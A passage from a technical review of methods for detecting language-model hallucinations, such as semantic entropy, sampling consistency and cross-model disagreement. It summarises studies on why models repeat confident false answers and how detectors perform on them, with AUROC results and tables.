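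On TriviaQA, ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the meanings alone reached 0.79, so the count captured most of the signal. On CoQA the averages were closer, at 1.8 and 1.3, and the AUROC was 0.77 for entropy and 0.66 for the count. A temperature of 0.5 worked best, because lower settings made the samples too alike and higher ones made them less accurate.

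Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test, published in *Nature*, with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. The models answered without the source passages, because they made too few errors to study when given them. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true reached 0.698. A probe trained to predict errors reached 0.687, and did worse when trained on questions from a different set.

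The result stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for each family and size of model. The method still ranks about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order. Some of these mistakes come from how the program groups answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The program put these in different groups and flagged the question, although the two answers don't contradict each other.

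Longer texts need an extra step, because two drafts of a biography may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the text into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three times. Each claim's risk score was the entropy over these answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. This score identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true. But once the system rejected more than the riskiest 20% of claims, a method that showed GPT-4 alternative answers before asking whether the claim was true did slightly better.

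Sampling several answers does not always beat scores that need only one. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by measuring the average similarity of five answers to each question. This score had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and between 0.74 and 0.76 on SQuAD, whose questions are about supplied passages. The probability that the model assigned to a single answer reached 0.84 on both, with no extra generation. Multiplying an uncertainty score based on that probability by a measure of inconsistency added almost nothing to the AUROC on these two sets, and lowered it from 0.84 to 0.79 on school arithmetic.

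Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA was 51% in the runs that tested consistency and 61% in those that tested probability, so the two scores did not rank the same answers and are not strictly comparable. The SQuAD test had only 310 questions, and the model got roughly 35 to 50 of them wrong.

These results may differ from those of the earlier studies because much of the probability of a full sentence depends on its wording, an effect that Farquhar and colleagues remove by grouping answers by meaning. When the answer is a single name, nearly all of the probability concerns the fact itself, so grouping has less to remove. Bouchard and Chauhan likewise found that the ranking of detectors changed considerably between question sets. They recommend a weighted average of several scores, with the weights tuned on graded answers from the intended use. In their experiments, this average usually did better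 than any of the individual scores.

### Whether right answers resemble the rest

All the sampling scores assume that a right answer resembles a model's other answers more than a wrong one does. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three statements that can be tested:

- Right answers resemble other right answers more than wrong answers resemble right ones ("Sim-Correct").
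- Right answers resemble each other more than wrong answers resemble each other ("Sim-Separate").
- Right answers resemble the whole set of answers, right and wrong, more than wrong answers do ("Sim-Any").

A working detector can use only Sim-Any, because the others require knowing which answers are right. In the 7, 2 and 1 split, if two answers have a similarity of 1 when they mean the same and 0 when they don't, each of the seven matches six of the nine other answers, for an average of 0.67. Each of the two matches one other answer, for an average of 0.11, and the last matches none. Sim-Any holds if the seven are right but fails if the two are right, in which case a detector that relied on it would give the most confidence to the seven wrong answers.

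Xiao and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to questions from eight datasets, covering question answering, summarisation and translating ordinary questions into database queries. For each statement, they compared the average similarities with a one-sided t-test at the 5% level. They found that the hypothesis often held across the three tasks, and that detectors they built on Sim-Any could outperform the closest existing methods.

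Xiao and colleagues tested their hypothesis at several scales, from a single question to a whole dataset. A whole dataset gives plenty of statistical power, but they point out that a significant result there is a poor guide to a detector's usefulness, because a detector must judge one question at a time. A single question, though, may have too few answers for a significant result. They therefore also divided each dataset into groups and looked for the smallest groups in which the hypothesis still held at least 80% of the time. Comparing pairs of answers gives more data than comparing one average per answer, but pairs that share an answer are not independent, so the pairwise tests may overstate significance.

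The tests are also least informative about questions that the model gets wrong in every sample. Such a question can't be tested alone because it has no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. Sim-Correct excludes it even when many questions are pooled, because it compares wrong answers only with right answers to the same question. Pooled tests of the other two statements include it, and unanimous false answers count against those statements. But the average over a dataset can still support the hypothesis when the model gives the same false answer every time to a substantial minority of questions.

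### Variation without fabrication

The opposite fault arises when a question has several right answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give the example of a request to name one essential component of the fire triangle. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They estimated how often a well-informed model should give each answer by counting how often the facts appear together in Wikipedia, and got 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. A model that gave exactly these proportions would have a semantic entropy of 1.09, higher than the 7, 2 and 1 split. A gate with a threshold of 1 would therefore withhold its answer, even though the model would never be wrong.

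Their theory explains why sampling works on trivia and fails here. They define a model's lack of knowledge as the distance between its probabilities p and the true proportions p*, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p* ln(p*/p). If only one answer is right, this distance reduces to −ln p(right answer). A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten answers gives the right one at most 10%, so its distance is at least 2.30. High entropy therefore always means a large distance. Low entropy usually means a small distance if the model is accurate on average, because such a model is seldom confidently wrong.

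When a question has several right answers, neither link holds. The same even spread of answers could match the true proportions exactly or be far from them, and no score computed from the model's probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

Tomov and colleagues tested six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on two sets of questions with more than one right answer, MAQA (468 questions) and AmbigQA (2,553). They measured the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher risk score also has the larger distance between the model's answer probabilities and the true proportions. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, as with the AUROC, but this measure does not count wrong answers.

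| Question set | Semantic entropy, range over six models |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one right answer | 0.73–0.91 |
| AmbigQA | 0.57–0.67 |
| MAQA | 0.52–0.59 |

On the most ambiguous questions, the relation reversed for many of the methods tested, so more variation went with a smaller distance.

These results show that entropy stops tracking what Tomov and colleagues call lack of knowledge, which differs from fabrication. Suppose a model names heat 98% of the time and fuel and oxygen 1% each. Its distance from the Wikipedia proportions is about 1.9, which would count as considerable ignorance. Yet all of its answers are true, and any of them would satisfy a user who asked for one component. The Wikipedia counts are also only a proxy for the models' training text, although other ways of counting gave similar proportions. The practical danger is that a gate will block a model for varying among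 correct answers. An operator can avoid some of these cases by asking for a complete list or a more specific fact, but summaries, translations and computer programs nearly always have many acceptable versions.

The experiment also covered TriviaQA, whose questions have a single right answer. It tested a base version and an instruction-trained version of each of the three model families. Semantic entropy scored 0.91 with the base version of Gemma 3 and 0.76 with the instruction-trained one. The score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen 2.5 but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1. Instruction training may therefore make semantic entropy a weaker warning of fabricated answers, although three families are too few to establish a rule.

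### Errors about facts the model knows

Some wrong answers vary little even though the model can state the relevant facts. To study them, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a set of 2,925 questions called Scientist QA. They used Wikipedia-linked profiles to pick pairs of scientists with very similar careers. For each pair, Google's Gemini model wrote a description that fitted both scientists except for one fact at the end, which ruled one of them out. The model being tested is given the description and the two names and must choose between them.

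In a simplified example from Hu and colleagues, a model must decide whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate the theory of special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because so much text connects him with relativity.

Each question comes with two more about the decisive fact, one for each scientist, which the model answers separately. Its answers show whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to low reasoning, answered both correctly for 76% of the Scientist QA items. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, and these mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, its overall error rate fell from 23.9% to 0.2%.

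They then tested several detectors on answers from Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On questions where the model had learned both facts, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.593 and semantic entropy 0.518. On the full set, the figures were 0.580 and 0.528, so semantic entropy was barely better than chance in both cases. Three detectors that used the model's activations ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. A program that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.987 on the full set, but those profiles contained the facts needed to settle the question.

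Hu and colleagues say that these errors are often confident, and their theory suggests a reason. They propose that a prompt activates competing associations and that the model favours the one that was more common in its training text. The odds of the false answer are roughly how many times as common the misleading association is as the correct one, multiplied by how many times as strongly it leads to its answer. If the misleading association is 20 times as common and both lead to their answers equally strongly, the model will choose the wrong scientist about 95% of the time, and ten samples will all give the same wrong name in 61% of trials. Asking again does not change these odds, because the prompt and the associations stay the same.

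The two-option format makes detection even harder. On an open question, a model that doesn't know the answer can scatter its guesses over many dates or names, but here only one wrong name is possible. Semantic entropy can separate wrong choices from right ones only if the model is less consistent when it is wrong. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about invented birthdays or dissertation titles, and Hu and colleagues explicitly say their conclusions don't cover open-ended fabrication caused by missing knowledge.

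Hu and colleagues could not inspect the training text, so the explanation based on frequency in that text remains a hypothesis. The results contradict one simple version of it, that models just prefer famous names. All eight model settings erred less often when the wrong scientist was the better known. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from associations between particular people and particular posts, prizes or fields.

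Scientist QA also reports error rates for more recent models and for models that reason before answering. More reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, and DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning version made errors on 10.6% of questions, against 37.2% for the ordinary version. GPT-5.2's error rate fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose slightly from 2.5% to 3.2%. Gemini's low rates may partly reflect its role in writing the questions. These runs did not measure how much the models' answers varied. The detectors ran only on Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, so the AUROC figures cannot be assumed to apply to the newer systems. Longer reasoning could make the remaining errors vary more, because each attempt may reason differently, or vary less, if the same misleading association leads every attempt to the same wrong answer.

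### Changing the question between attempts

If the prompt itself triggers the error, a different prompt may avoid it. A model that picks Einstein every time in the two-name question may contradict itself when asked directly who formulated special relativity. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing a model's final answer with facts it gives separately, and abstaining when they conflict, but they have not tested this.

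*Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (2024) introduces a similar method called DiverseAgentEntropy. It generates several questions that all require knowing the answer to the original, instead of repeating the original. For the lighthouse, these might include how old it was in 1950 and which decade's shipping lists should first include it. Copies of the same model, called agents, each answer a different question. They then receive one another's questions and answers and may revise their answers. The method measures how much the agents still differ on the original question.

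To test which parts of the procedure mattered, the researchers compared it with two reduced versions, one that used five different questions but no interaction between agents, and one in which the agents interacted but all worked from the original question. The full method did better than both, so varied wording and discussion each contributed. With five agents, more rounds of discussion generally improved the results.

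Rephrasing a question can itself cause answers to vary if the new version requires a different answer. The researchers used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to check 500 generated questions from each of two models. It rated about 95% from each as still requiring the same answer as the original, and about 96% to 97% as meeting the test for diversity, a difference in wording of at least 20%. By this check, about one question in 20 no longer required the original answer, so different answers to it may show only that the question has changed.

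*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) keeps the question the same but steers the model towards answers that differ in meaning, so that fewer samples are wasted on rewordings. It reports better uncertainty estimates than earlier methods on several question-answering tasks. Changing the question goes further because it can expose a conflict between confident answers from separate conversations, but only if such a conflict exists. If the model has learned 1887 as the lighthouse's opening date and that date is false, it can still calculate that the building was 63 years old in 1950, and every version of the question will lead back to the same false year.

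## Experiments on fabrications that repeat

A stable fabrication is a false answer that one model gives repeatedly, such as 1887 for the lighthouse. How much these answers weaken sampling as a warning of fabrication depends on how many of the model's errors are stable and whether they can be detected another way.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) investigated both with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 write one token at a time. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill it in over many steps. The models answered between 200 and 1,050 questions from each of TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining facts) and PopQA (short questions about subjects from famous to obscure). Each model answered every question three times, and a question counted as an error only if none of the three answers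 contained an accepted answer.

Darshan and colleagues then divided the errors into two groups. An error was repeated (a "Ghost", in their terms) if at least two of the three wrong answers matched, and scattered ("Flickering") if all three differed. For example, when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, LLaDA answered "baseball" all three times, though the correct answer is football. When asked who composed *The Mission*, it answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, though the correct answer is Ennio Morricone.

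Disagreement among the three answers separated scattered errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For repeated errors, the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, from clearly worse than guessing to slightly better.

### Removing the circularity

Much of that difference follows from the definitions. Suppose the disagreement score is the share of the three pairs of answers that don't match. Three different answers score 1, two matching answers and an odd one score 0.67, and three matching answers score 0. Every scattered error therefore scores 1 by definition, so the AUROC for scattered errors falls below 1 only to the extent that right answers scatter too. Darshan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.94 to −1.00 between the statistic that defines the groups and the one that scores them. They therefore treat the raw gap as a description of how such detectors behave, not as independent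 evidence.

The grading rule also helps explain how repeated errors could score below 0.5. A question stayed out of the error group if at least one of its three answers was right, so some of the "right" questions had two wrong answers and therefore showed disagreement.

Darshan and colleagues tested whether other scores distinguished the same groups. One score measured how much the wording of the full responses differed. Another used a small language model to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distances between the lists. A third used only data on how a diffusion model filled in a single response, such as how early it fixed the words of the answer and its confidence in them at that point.

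| Score | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, scattered errors | Gap within each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among short answers | 0.34–0.55 | 0.80–0.96 | 0.35–0.46 |
| Difference in words, full responses | 0.46–0.75 | 0.69–0.88 | 0.13–0.29 |
| Difference in meaning, full responses | 0.53–0.81 | 0.63–0.89 | 0.08–0.26 |
| Steps within one response (diffusion models) | 0.60–0.79 | 0.64–0.89 | 0.04–0.16 |

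The gaps in words and meaning were smaller than the raw gap but positive in all 12 combinations of model and question set, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. But both scores compare the same three responses used to assign the groups, and responses that give the same answer tend to share words. Darshan and colleagues could remove that link only for LLaDA, which had answered 50 questions from each set 18 times. They repeatedly split the 18 responses at random, using nine to assign the groups and the other nine to compute the scores. The gap stayed near 0.3 on TriviaQA and was 0.14 in words and 0.08 in meaning on HotpotQA. On PopQA it shrank to 0.07 and 0.02, and the gap in meaning was positive in only 76% of the splits.

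The score based on a single response avoids the problem. With that score, the gap was statistically significant on all three sets for LLaDA but only on PopQA for Dream. Repeated errors do seem harder to detect, but by a much smaller margin than in the raw figures.

Detectors of other kinds have the same difficulty. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition, counting an error as repeated only if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's answer at temperature zero. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 for these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 for the rest. The average probability of the answer's tokens also did poorly on repeated errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63, against 0.65 to 0.86 for the rest. The result for token probability is partly circular as well, since a model repeats an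 answer 15 times only if it gives that answer a high probability.

The fairest comparison uses probes that Tan and colleagues trained on graded answers to evaluate one response at a time. When they trained and tested a probe on the same question set, it reached 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on other errors. The model's activations therefore contain some sign of a repeated error even when its answers never vary. Adding a second model's activations raised the scores further.

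### How many errors repeat

The estimated rate of repeated errors depends heavily on when two answers count as the same. Darshan and colleagues first counted two answers as the same if they shared at least half of their combined words. They then tried the stricter entailment test used for semantic entropy.

| Model | Repeated share of errors, matched by words | Matched by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 65–77% | 20–44% |
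| Qwen2.5 | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1 | 62–67% | 37–56% |
| Dream | 16–30% | 7–20% |

Across the three question sets, the headline range of 16% to 77% falls to 7% to 56% under the stricter test. On PopQA, LLaDA drops from first place to third, although Darshan and colleagues write that the order of the models stays the same. Only Dream stays in the same place, last, on every set.

Three samples are also too few to classify a single question reliably. The model in the earlier lighthouse example gives its five wrong years probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%. At least two of three answers would match in 65% of trials, so the question would usually count as a repeated error, even though ten samples show that the model is guessing. On the LLaDA questions with 18 responses, labels based on three samples agreed with labels based on all 18 for about 79% of the errors.

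String matching causes other grading errors. When asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama replied three times that there are several such cathedrals and that it could not determine the answer. This counts as a repeated hallucination, although the reply contained no invented fact. Llama also gave "Fenn St. Secondary Modern" as the fictional school in *Please Sir!*, and the grading program marked it wrong because the key has "Fenn Street School". An automated recheck of LLaDA's 1,214 repeated errors found only six that were right in meaning, so grading errors of this kind may be rare. But the recheck covered only LLaDA, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

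How good a detector appears can depend on the mix of errors a model makes, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another, even on the same questions. On TriviaQA, disagreement was useless for detecting the repeated errors of both LLaDA and Dream (AUROC 0.51 for each), and it detected LLaDA's scattered errors better than Dream's (0.96 against 0.88). But its AUROC over all errors was lower for LLaDA, at 0.61 against a calculated value of about 0.77 for Dream, because 77% of LLaDA's errors were repeated and only 30% of Dream's were.

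The same question can produce a repeated error in one model and varying errors in another. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 of 600 shared questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's errors varied. The reverse happened on 17, and both models repeated their errors on only 67. When asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA gave *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and neither model's software exposes a temperature setting. Dream's answers may vary because of what it learned or because of how its sampler draws them.

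Other estimates vary just as widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), over 68% of a class of confident errors by instruction-trained models persisted across ten samples. That study selected errors for their confidence, so the figure should be higher than it would be for all errors. Among answers with an average token probability of at least 95%, agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.54.

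Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models may therefore make fewer errors in total, but sampling would miss a greater proportion of them.

Reasoning before answering may have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that it makes a model's errors more consistent. The paper also cites a test by Ding (2026) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. When more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement depended on an option's position in the list rather than its content.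 Position can't explain agreement on a date or title invented without a list of options.

### Four kinds of error and the detectors meant to catch them

A model can repeat an answer without giving it a high probability. It might name 1887 every time but hedge differently on each attempt, so the year is stable but the wording is improbable. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) therefore classifies errors by both consistency and token confidence, and predicts which detectors can catch each kind. The detectors are consistency checks, scores based on token probabilities, and a "judge", which is a language model asked to rate the answer.

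| | Answers vary | Answers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| High token confidence | **Drift:** consistency check or judge | **Entrenched:** only a judge trained independently of the model |
| Low token confidence | **Confabulation:** any of the three | **Knotted:** token probabilities or judge |

Part of this map is true by definition, since a consistency check cannot flag answers that agree, but the claim that a judge catches Entrenched errors needs evidence. Chauhan tested the map on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 questions from each of four sets and five samples per question. Chauhan set the cut-off between high and low at the score that best separated right answers from wrong ones in that test.

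The first test covered wrong answers on which the judge and the consistency check disagreed. When the model repeated its answer, the judge had caught an error that the consistency check missed, and when its answers varied, the reverse was true. For Llama on PopQA, 72% of the disagreements involved repeated answers, so the judge often caught what the consistency check missed, as predicted. For GPT-4o on PopQA, 70% were in the Confabulation cell, where answers vary, so the consistency check caught those errors and the judge missed them. Chauhan presents this as strong support for the map, arguing that consistency cannot help with Confabulation, but the map lists consistency as a way to detect it. The test also shows only where the detectors disagree, so it does not measure what share of Entrenched errors a judge catches.

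For the second test, Chauhan predicted how different kinds of question would be classified. Questions about popular subjects should be mostly Entrenched, and between 53% and 87% of them were. But these figures include correct answers, which are also likely to be confident and repeated when the subject is famous. GPT-4o answered 70% of all PopQA questions correctly, so many of its "Entrenched" answers were probably true. There were only 45 popular subjects, and only Llama's results for them differed clearly from its results for moderately popular subjects. Darshan and colleagues also found no support for popularity as an explanation of repeated errors on PopQA, where it predicted which errors would repeat with an AUROC of 0.41.

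Unanswerable questions from the SelfAware set were also expected to be Entrenched, and 62% to 72% were. For GPT-4o and Gemini, however, the consistency score counted only word-for-word matches and was zero for every question. The cut-off put all their responses in the "repeated" half of the table, even though no two were identical. Chauhan recognises that this makes the Knotted share for these models an artifact, but the Entrenched share is an artifact for the same reason.

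Chauhan also describes these questions as a "universal blind spot", because 13 of 15 scores fell below 0.5 for GPT-4o. The grading program counted a response as a fabrication unless it contained one of a list of phrases such as "I don't know", so a response that explained in other words why a question has no answer would have counted as a fabrication. Only 47 of GPT-4o's 500 responses passed. These were the ones that expressed doubt, so the low scores may have arisen partly because doubtful responses look less confident than assertive ones.

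The results on HaluEval, a set built to provoke hallucinations, are more informative because the models answered most of its questions wrong. Llama answered 18% correctly, GPT-4o 30% and Gemini 33%. Even if every right answer was in the "repeated" group, at least 49% of Llama's wrong answers, 63% of GPT-4o's and 67% of Gemini's must also have been in that group. These are shares above a cut-off chosen for each test, so they can't be compared with a count of unanimous errors, but they do suggest that repetition is not confined to small models.

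About 30% of GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers about rare subjects were Entrenched, when most were expected to be Confabulation. Chauhan's explanation is that PopQA builds its questions from templates, such as asking for a person's occupation, and a model that knows nothing about the person may settle on a common answer like "politician" and repeat it. LLaDA's three answers of "baseball" for a Japanese footballer could be a guess of this kind. If this explanation is right, stable fabrications come not only from widespread misconceptions but also from ignorance, whenever the type of question suggests an obvious guess.

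### Confident errors about facts the model can give

Some models repeat a false answer to a question under one prompt but answer the same question correctly under another. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first looked for questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one at temperature zero and five at 0.5. They then added a short introduction before each question. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, were taking a test they only needed to pass, and the text contained a few spelling mistakes.

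The six main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. After Simhi and colleagues discarded doubtful cases, the models still got about 2% to 20% of these known questions wrong. In 10% to 40% of the errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated errors from right answers, whether certainty was measured by token probability, the gap in probability between the top two tokens, or semantic entropy. Instruction training made confidence a less reliable sign of a right answer. About 20% of errors began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version.

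To test whether these errors were more than noise, Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors from the two introductions. When confidence was measured by token probability, the overlap (the number of questions in both groups divided by the number in either) was 18% to 36%, against 3% to 13% for random groups of errors of the same size. But the least confident errors also overlapped by 10% to 29%. For the base models, the confident errors overlapped only slightly more than the least confident ones, while for instruction-trained Mistral on TriviaQA the overlap was 36% for the confident errors and 14% for the least confident.

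Some of the answers counted as confident errors may not be errors. Of the six examples that Simhi and colleagues print, two look defensible. One model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, where the answer key has "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. The key has June Lockhart, from the original series, but Parker played the part in the 2018 remake. The Alice and Bob introduction could also lead a model to imitate a mediocre student, but models also made confident errors when given the child's request, which doesn't suggest that role.

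Withholding uncertain answers left many of these errors in place, and a score based on the number of different answers among the samples did worst. In the final version of the paper, published in November 2025, Simhi and colleagues report that a probe-based method did better than existing ones.

Asking the plain question would have exposed the errors, since the model had answered it correctly every time. Kim and colleagues treat a right answer under any tested wording as evidence that the model can recall the fact without retraining or extra information. Comparing answers across wordings could therefore catch these errors, but it may also flag many other answers. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) found over 50% inconsistency across prompts on Med-HALT, a medical test. They conclude that existing detectors detect consistency, not correctness. A gate that withheld every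 answer that changed with the wording could lose much of its coverage on such a test.

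## Experiments that compare different models

Sampling cannot expose a false answer that a model gives every time, but a second model may expose it by answering differently. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model answers three times that 3691 is not prime, offering false divisors such as 7 and 13. A second model correctly answers that 3691 is prime. The first model also answers correctly when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are 1 and itself.

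Zhang and colleagues tested both remedies on GPT-3.5 with 250 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Comparing ten samples from GPT-3.5 gave AUROCs of 0.74 on HotpotQA and 0.71 on Natural Questions. They then compared GPT-3.5's answer with the answers that Guanaco, an open model with 33 billion parameters, gave to the same question and ten rewordings of it. This raised the AUROCs to 0.88 and 0.73. Replacing Guanaco with the smaller Falcon-7B gave 0.83 and 0.68, so on Natural Questions the weaker second model did worse than comparing samples from GPT-3.5 alone.

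Comparison with either second model missed most of the false answers to questions about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Every answer under test was false, but comparison with Guanaco flagged only 46% of them and comparison with Falcon 21%, because both models often declined to answer and a refusal does not contradict the answer being checked.

*CrossCheckGPT* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2024) ranks whole models rather than single answers. It scores each model by how far the outputs of several other models support its responses. The paper applies this method to multimodal models, which can take in images or sound as well as text.

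### The average distance between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built a score that needs only the text of the answers. It starts from a measure of how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. Let S be the average similarity among one model's own answers to a question, and C the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. Then

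aleatoric uncertainty = 1 − S

epistemic uncertainty = S − C

total uncertainty = (1 − S) + (S − C) = 1 − C

S cancels, so the total is the average distance between the model's answers and the other models' answers. The model's consistency affects this total only indirectly, because a model whose answers vary widely cannot often match the others.

Hamidieh and colleagues use their labels more loosely than the standard definitions. They call instability in a single model's answers aleatoric uncertainty, whatever its cause. A model that never learned a date and guesses a different year each time would therefore score high on aleatoric uncertainty, although uncertainty from missing knowledge is usually called epistemic.

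The lighthouse, which opened in 1883, shows how the three quantities behave. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they give the same year and 0 otherwise. The scores are for the first model.

| First model | Second and third models | 1 − S | S − C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1887 | One always 1891, the other always 1910 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1887 | Both always 1887 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1883 | Both always 1887 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
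| Five different years, as in the ten answers at the start | One always 1891, the other always 1910 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.85 |

In the first row, each of the three models repeats one false answer, and the three answers differ. Sampling any one model gives no warning, but the total is at its maximum. In the second row, the models share an error, which the total does not detect at all. In the third row, the only model with the right year gets the highest possible risk score because the other two make the same mistake.

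The formula for epistemic uncertainty began as a distance between the model and an ideal model whose answers would follow the true distribution. Nobody has such a model, so Hamidieh and colleagues replace it with a group of real ones and assume that the group's pooled answers match the truth. That assumption is false in the second and third rows. It is most plausible when the models make different errors that cancel out.

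### Five small models on ten tasks

The main experiment used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The ten tasks included seven sets of questions, school arithmetic (GSM8K), translation from German to English and summaries of news articles. To keep the comparison fair, Hamidieh and colleagues computed both measures from ten answers per question, using ten from one model for within-model instability and two from each of the five models for the total. A larger Llama model graded the answers against a key. In a manual check of 100 grades, people disagreed with it on fewer than 6%.

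The table gives averages over the five models for six of the tasks. The last two columns show the accuracy of the answers that remain after a gate withholds the riskiest 20%.

| Task | AUROC, within-model instability | AUROC, total | Accuracy at 80% coverage, instability | Accuracy at 80% coverage, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.73 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| CoQA | 0.66 | 0.80 | 96.5% | 97.8% |
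| Translation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.65 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.56 | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The gain of 0.15 on HotpotQA is the best supported of the large ones. Each task had only 100 questions, and on CoQA and translation the models got nearly all of them right. Qwen made three errors on CoQA, and all five models together made 23, compared with 183 on HotpotQA. With only three wrong answers, the AUROC can change a great deal if one of them is ranked differently. Some results also differ within the paper. One table gives translation averages of 0.32 and 0.38 instead of 0.74 and 0.87, and another run on TriviaQA gives a total of 0.87 instead of 0.82.

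For a gate, the benefit at 80% coverage is smaller than the AUROC suggests. The five models answered about 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so 100 answers contain about 37 wrong ones. Withholding 20 answers at random would remove about seven wrong answers. Withholding the 20 with the highest within-model instability would remove about ten wrong answers and ten right ones, and ranking by the total instead would remove about twelve wrong and eight right. Selective risk would fall from 37% with no gate to 34% with instability and 31% with the total.

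Stricter gates benefit more from using the total. Averaged over all levels of coverage, selective risk on HotpotQA was 30% with instability and 21% with the total. The total lowered this average on all ten tasks, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, where it did slightly worse than instability at 80% coverage.

Taking more samples from one model did not work as well as comparing different models. On TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues compared 20 answers from a single model with one answer from each of five models. The AUROC was 0.71 to 0.84 for the single model and 0.84 to 0.93 for the five models. This result would be expected if a model tends to repeat the same fabricated answer when sampled again.

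Results are more mixed when the total is compared with other scores. For Mistral's answers on eight tasks, the total had the highest average AUROC, at 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best of 14 other scores. But at least one other score beat it on four of the eight tasks, and SelfCheckGPT, the sampling method of Manakul and colleagues, reached 0.77 on GSM8K, compared with 0.61 for the total.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Using the total instead of within-model instability raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it rose from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still close to guessing.

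Running time depends on the hardware. Five models generate the same total number of answers as one, but they take longer to load. On a single graphics processor, a TriviaQA run took 392 seconds with five models and 244 seconds with one. With five processors in parallel, the five-model run took about 78 seconds.

### Why shared right answers help

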